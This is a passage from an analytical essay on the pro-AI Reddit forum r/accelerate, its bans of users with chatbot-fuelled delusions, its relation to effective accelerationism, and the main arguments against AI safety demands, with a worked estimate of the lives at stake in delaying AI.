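The case is weaker when it comes to the users. Moderators aren't clinicians, and they could judge only from posts. Good Internet's *One flew over Latent Space*, a sceptical commentary from the time, questioned whether the posts were serious or trolling. Moderators can remove a disruptive post without knowing that, but they need to know before telling the whole forum that more than 100 people were delusional. The announcement also called them "schizoposters", which insults people with schizophrenia and gives someone who is ill another reason to trust the chatbot over other people.

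A ban also leaves the user alone with the chatbot. Brooks and others have found company in a support group for people with similar experiences. One member, James, told Michigan Public that he had got "dopamine from every prompt" while he believed he was talking to a digital god. Moderators can't provide treatment, but they could easily link to such a group in the ban message.

The announcement is still notable because moderators who exclude decels had no obvious interest in publicising a harm from AI. The users they were banning, if anything, believed in AI too much. The moderators may have wanted to distance their own hopes for superhuman AI from claims that someone's chatbot was already a god. Even so, they publicly blamed the chatbots as well as the users.

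## Is it part of e/acc, and what does it show about opposition to AI safety?

r/accelerate shares a vocabulary and a main goal with effective accelerationism (e/acc), but nobody seems to have documented a link between the two, such as a common founder, moderator or funder. The forum also reveals little about why people oppose AI safety demands. They have at least four quite different reasons, and press coverage of r/accelerate doesn't seem to say which of them its members hold.

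### From a tweet to a manifesto

e/acc began on Twitter in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several users replied by asking what it was. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members fear that AI could wipe out humanity. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to the encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism*.

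Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second author being another pseudonymous Twitter user, set out the doctrine that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (loosely, disorder). The universe therefore favours futures in which more of this happens.
2. Life and intelligence came out of this process. Companies and states compete for resources in a similar way, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
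3. A theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher links the speed at which a population's average fitness changes to how much fitness varies within it. By analogy, a society adapts faster when people can try many different things.
4. Heavy regulation reduces that variety. People should let markets find uses for new technology and hurry the process towards a "technocapital singularity".

The weakest step is from physics to ethics. A commenter under the post imagines a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because the "will of the universe" is for her body to feed other living things. The comparison is slightly unfair, but it's true that a process can be natural or likely without being good. The physics doesn't support hurrying either, because thermodynamics is mostly about which changes can happen, and much less about how fast they happen or should happen.

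The analogy with evolution has a different problem. Selection works only if some variants survive when others fail, which wouldn't happen if one failed AI experiment killed everybody.

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 is more conventional. He argues that technology is good for people, free markets are the best way to produce it, and regulation gets in the way. He calls accelerationism "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project). Fortune (2023) points out that he describes markets and innovation as an endless upward spiral but says almost nothing about centuries of crashes.

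Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and named Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", DT Next reported. He also has money at stake, since his venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### e/acc in 2026

By 2026, some observers considered e/acc more or less dead. They thought it had depended on a feeling of rebellion, which was hard to keep up once AI became an ordinary part of work.

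Andreessen's firm, a16z, hasn't given up on the ideas, though. On 1 January 2026, it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode. Verdon has also discussed e/acc with the physicist Steve Hsu in an undated interview for a documentary. The chapters of Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* include "Accelerate or Die" and "Pause Debate".

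E/acc's ideas have probably lasted better than its label. In a hostile account, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes the belief that building superhuman AI as fast as possible is a moral imperative, and says such beliefs are no longer confined to the fringes of the tech industry. Contempt for effective altruism has also spread. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that in September an X account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post fits e/acc's old quarrel with effective altruism, but doesn't show that whoever runs the account belongs to e/acc.

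### Shared words, no documented link

The strongest reason to connect r/accelerate with e/acc is the word "decel", which spread with the movement, but using the word is weak evidence of membership. According to Studio Dirt, by around September 2023 it was one of many labels in use, along with "doomers" and "safetycels" (people who want safety to come first).

The directory blurb that is very probably r/accelerate's doesn't mention e/acc, at least in the part the directory shows, but it does call the community "Singularitarian". The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru put singularitarianism and effective altruism in the same family of ideologies, which they named "TESCREAL", as Mathur explains. If they are right, r/accelerate's description of itself draws on the same tradition as effective altruism, the movement that e/acc was named to mock, which makes it harder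 to place the forum in e/acc's camp.

The aims overlap more clearly, since both groups want AI to advance quickly and look forward to some kind of singularity. But Jezos and bayeslord wanted civilisation to grow by capturing ever more energy, while r/accelerate's members might simply want cures, abundance or an end to work.

e/acc's leaders include a famous investor and a physicist with a large following, while r/accelerate is run by volunteer moderators. The moderators quoted in the press are anonymous.

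e/acc's politics are mostly libertarian. One supporter, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, thinks that the world needs a strong dose of libertarianism, though he describes himself as more moderate in practice. The part of r/accelerate's probable blurb that is available takes no position on markets, taxes or parties. A socialist who hopes that AI will free people from their jobs would seem to be as welcome as a venture capitalist.

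The delusion bans suggest another difference. Andreessen's manifesto lists "trust and safety" among the names for what he considers a campaign of demoralisation against technology. In the tech industry, that phrase means protecting users and removing harmful material. r/accelerate's moderators did similar work as volunteers and publicly blamed chatbots for making vulnerable people worse. They may agree with much of the manifesto, but they evidently don't treat every warning about AI as an attack on progress.

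### Forums for mocking AI's critics

Pro-AI forums on Reddit have different purposes. r/DefendingAIArt is mostly about AI-generated pictures, and r/accelerate is about the future of AI. r/SlopcoreCirclejerk exists largely to make fun of people who dislike AI.

brennan.day's */r/SlopcoreCirclejerk and the Men who are pro-AI* (2026) describes it as a mocking imitation of anti-AI communities. Its users swap tips on provoking "luddites", and one commenter recommended posing as a luddite, posting an AI-made image as bait and watching real critics defend it. A forum like this needs a supply of opponents to laugh at, whereas r/accelerate's rule is meant to keep them out.

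Mocking an illustrator who is angry about AI pictures has little to do with AI safety. The mocker might support strict safety tests for powerful models, and the illustrator might never have thought about human extinction. One reader's objection to the article's method also applies to r/accelerate. The reader said that visiting a subreddit made for mockery "in no way counts as 'research'" and that you have to talk to people to find out what they are like.

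### "The risk is small"

Demands for AI safety range from testing models before release to a worldwide pause. Some people oppose them because they think the danger is exaggerated or easy to manage.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is a prominent example. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology.

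Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superhuman AI forever, replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

Neither argument is conclusive. A filter for manipulative messages wouldn't help much if a developer lost control of its own system, and trial and error works only if people survive the errors. But Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can guarantee AI will always be safe. The same is true of many technologies, and it doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

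Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Evidence could therefore narrow this disagreement in principle. However, podcast guests aren't a representative sample of any wider group.

### "Delay costs lives"

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventable deaths caused by holding AI back are "a form of murder". AI safety advocates reply that rushing could also kill people, so both risks should be weighed.

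The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If we count only people now alive and assume that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction, it would save, on average, 8.2 billion lives multiplied by that reduction. The lives lost and saved are equal when the reduction is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

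So a year's delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives on average, more than would be lost by waiting. If it cut the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 41 million, fewer than would be lost.

The answer moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 |
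| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.08 |
| AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, so it may never save anybody | 0.38 |
| 100 billion future people count as much as those now alive | 0.06 |
| Each prevented death adds 15 years of life, while extinction costs 45 years per person | 0.25 |
| Each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes, which AI would remove | 0.86 |

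Each row changes one assumption, and the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Longer delays require larger reductions in risk. If deaths and population stayed the same, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.6 percentage points, and the tenth year would probably reduce the risk less than the first.

More realistic assumptions usually make delay easier to justify. AI wouldn't prevent every death at once, since new drugs need trials and many people lack basic health care. A pause on the most powerful general models could also let work on narrower medical AI continue.

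But the sum doesn't show that a delay would make anyone safer. If careful companies stopped while careless ones caught up, the risk could rise, and the delay would then add danger as well as postpone the benefits. Someone who puts the total risk below 0.76% should also reject a year's delay under the original assumptions, because a delay can't remove more risk than exists. The disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and what people would do with the extra time.

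### "Regulation concentrates power"

A person can take AI risk seriously and still fear the people who would be put in charge of managing it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that regulators rely on models of society that are too simple, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top can spoil the whole system. It favors competition on the grounds that no single failure can then bring everything down.

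This is a good argument against giving one agency control over all AI development. It is much weaker against requiring companies to test their models or report accidents, because that requirement leaves many developers in business.

Supporters of AI safety can also reply that having no rules may concentrate power in a few companies. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* makes the related point that leaving decisions about technology to markets favours venture capitalists like Andreessen. Both dangers are real, and which is worse depends on the rule.

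### "AI may succeed us"

A few accelerationists wouldn't necessarily mind if AI replaced humanity. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They compared putting humans first to the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and pointed out that humans wouldn't exist if earlier species had stopped other species from succeeding them. This view removes one of the main reasons to guard against human extinction, though it doesn't go as far as welcoming it.

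The obvious reply is that people now alive have a strong interest in not being killed, and nobody has asked them. The successors might also lack consciousness, and then nobody would enjoy the future they built. Jezos and bayeslord dismissed this worry, claiming without evidence that evolution would favour conscious machines.

This view fits badly with Andreessen's argument that slowing AI is "murder" because AI could save lives. If saving lives matters that much, so does whether AI kills people. Treating accelerationists as a single bloc hides the fact that someone who joined r/accelerate hoping to live to 200 could be appalled by the idea of machines replacing humans.

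### Does "decel" shut down debate?

Critics say the word "decel" lets accelerationists dismiss people without answering them. *e/acc towards what?* argues for much faster progress but disagrees with accelerationists about its direction, and objects that the label makes this position sound like a wish for less progress. 404 Media's reporter expected to be called a decel for criticising Andreessen. The reporter accused Andreessen of misrepresenting his critics, saying that most of them like technology and want a say in how companies use it.

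Andreessen partly answers this in his manifesto, where he writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. An accelerationist could add that the label describes what a policy would do, whatever its supporters intend. A pause slows AI down even if the person proposing it loves technology, and "doomer" and "accelerationist" are simplifications too.

That defence works for someone who wants a general pause, but not for the many others the label covers. The critics are mostly right about the word's practical effect, because it makes those people's reasons seem unimportant.

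### How far can the forum stand for the public?

r/accelerate is a very poor guide to public opinion, because a forum that turns away AI's opponents leaves out many of the half of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI.

Opinion also varies by gender and political party. In a 2026 survey by the polling group Data for Progress, cited in an article on brennan.day, men viewed generative AI favourably by a margin of 16 points, while women viewed it unfavourably by 10. In a population split evenly between men and women, the margin would be about three points in favour. An all-male forum of otherwise typical people would therefore have a margin 13 points higher than the public's. The article offers only an intuition that pro-AI forums are mostly male, and r/accelerate's own mix is unknown. The article also reports that Republicans view AI favourably by 11 points, while Democrats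 and independents tend to view it unfavourably.

These polls measure how people feel about AI, not how fast they want it to advance. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still support a pause, or dislike chatbots but distrust regulators even more.

The forum's size is also weak evidence of how many people share its views. If only 1% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States wanted AI developed as fast as possible, that would be 2.7 million people, nearly 90 times the 30,911 members in what is probably r/accelerate's listing. Moderators also remove people who argue for slowing down, so the forum would show almost no support for a slowdown whether 10% or 90% of the public wanted one.
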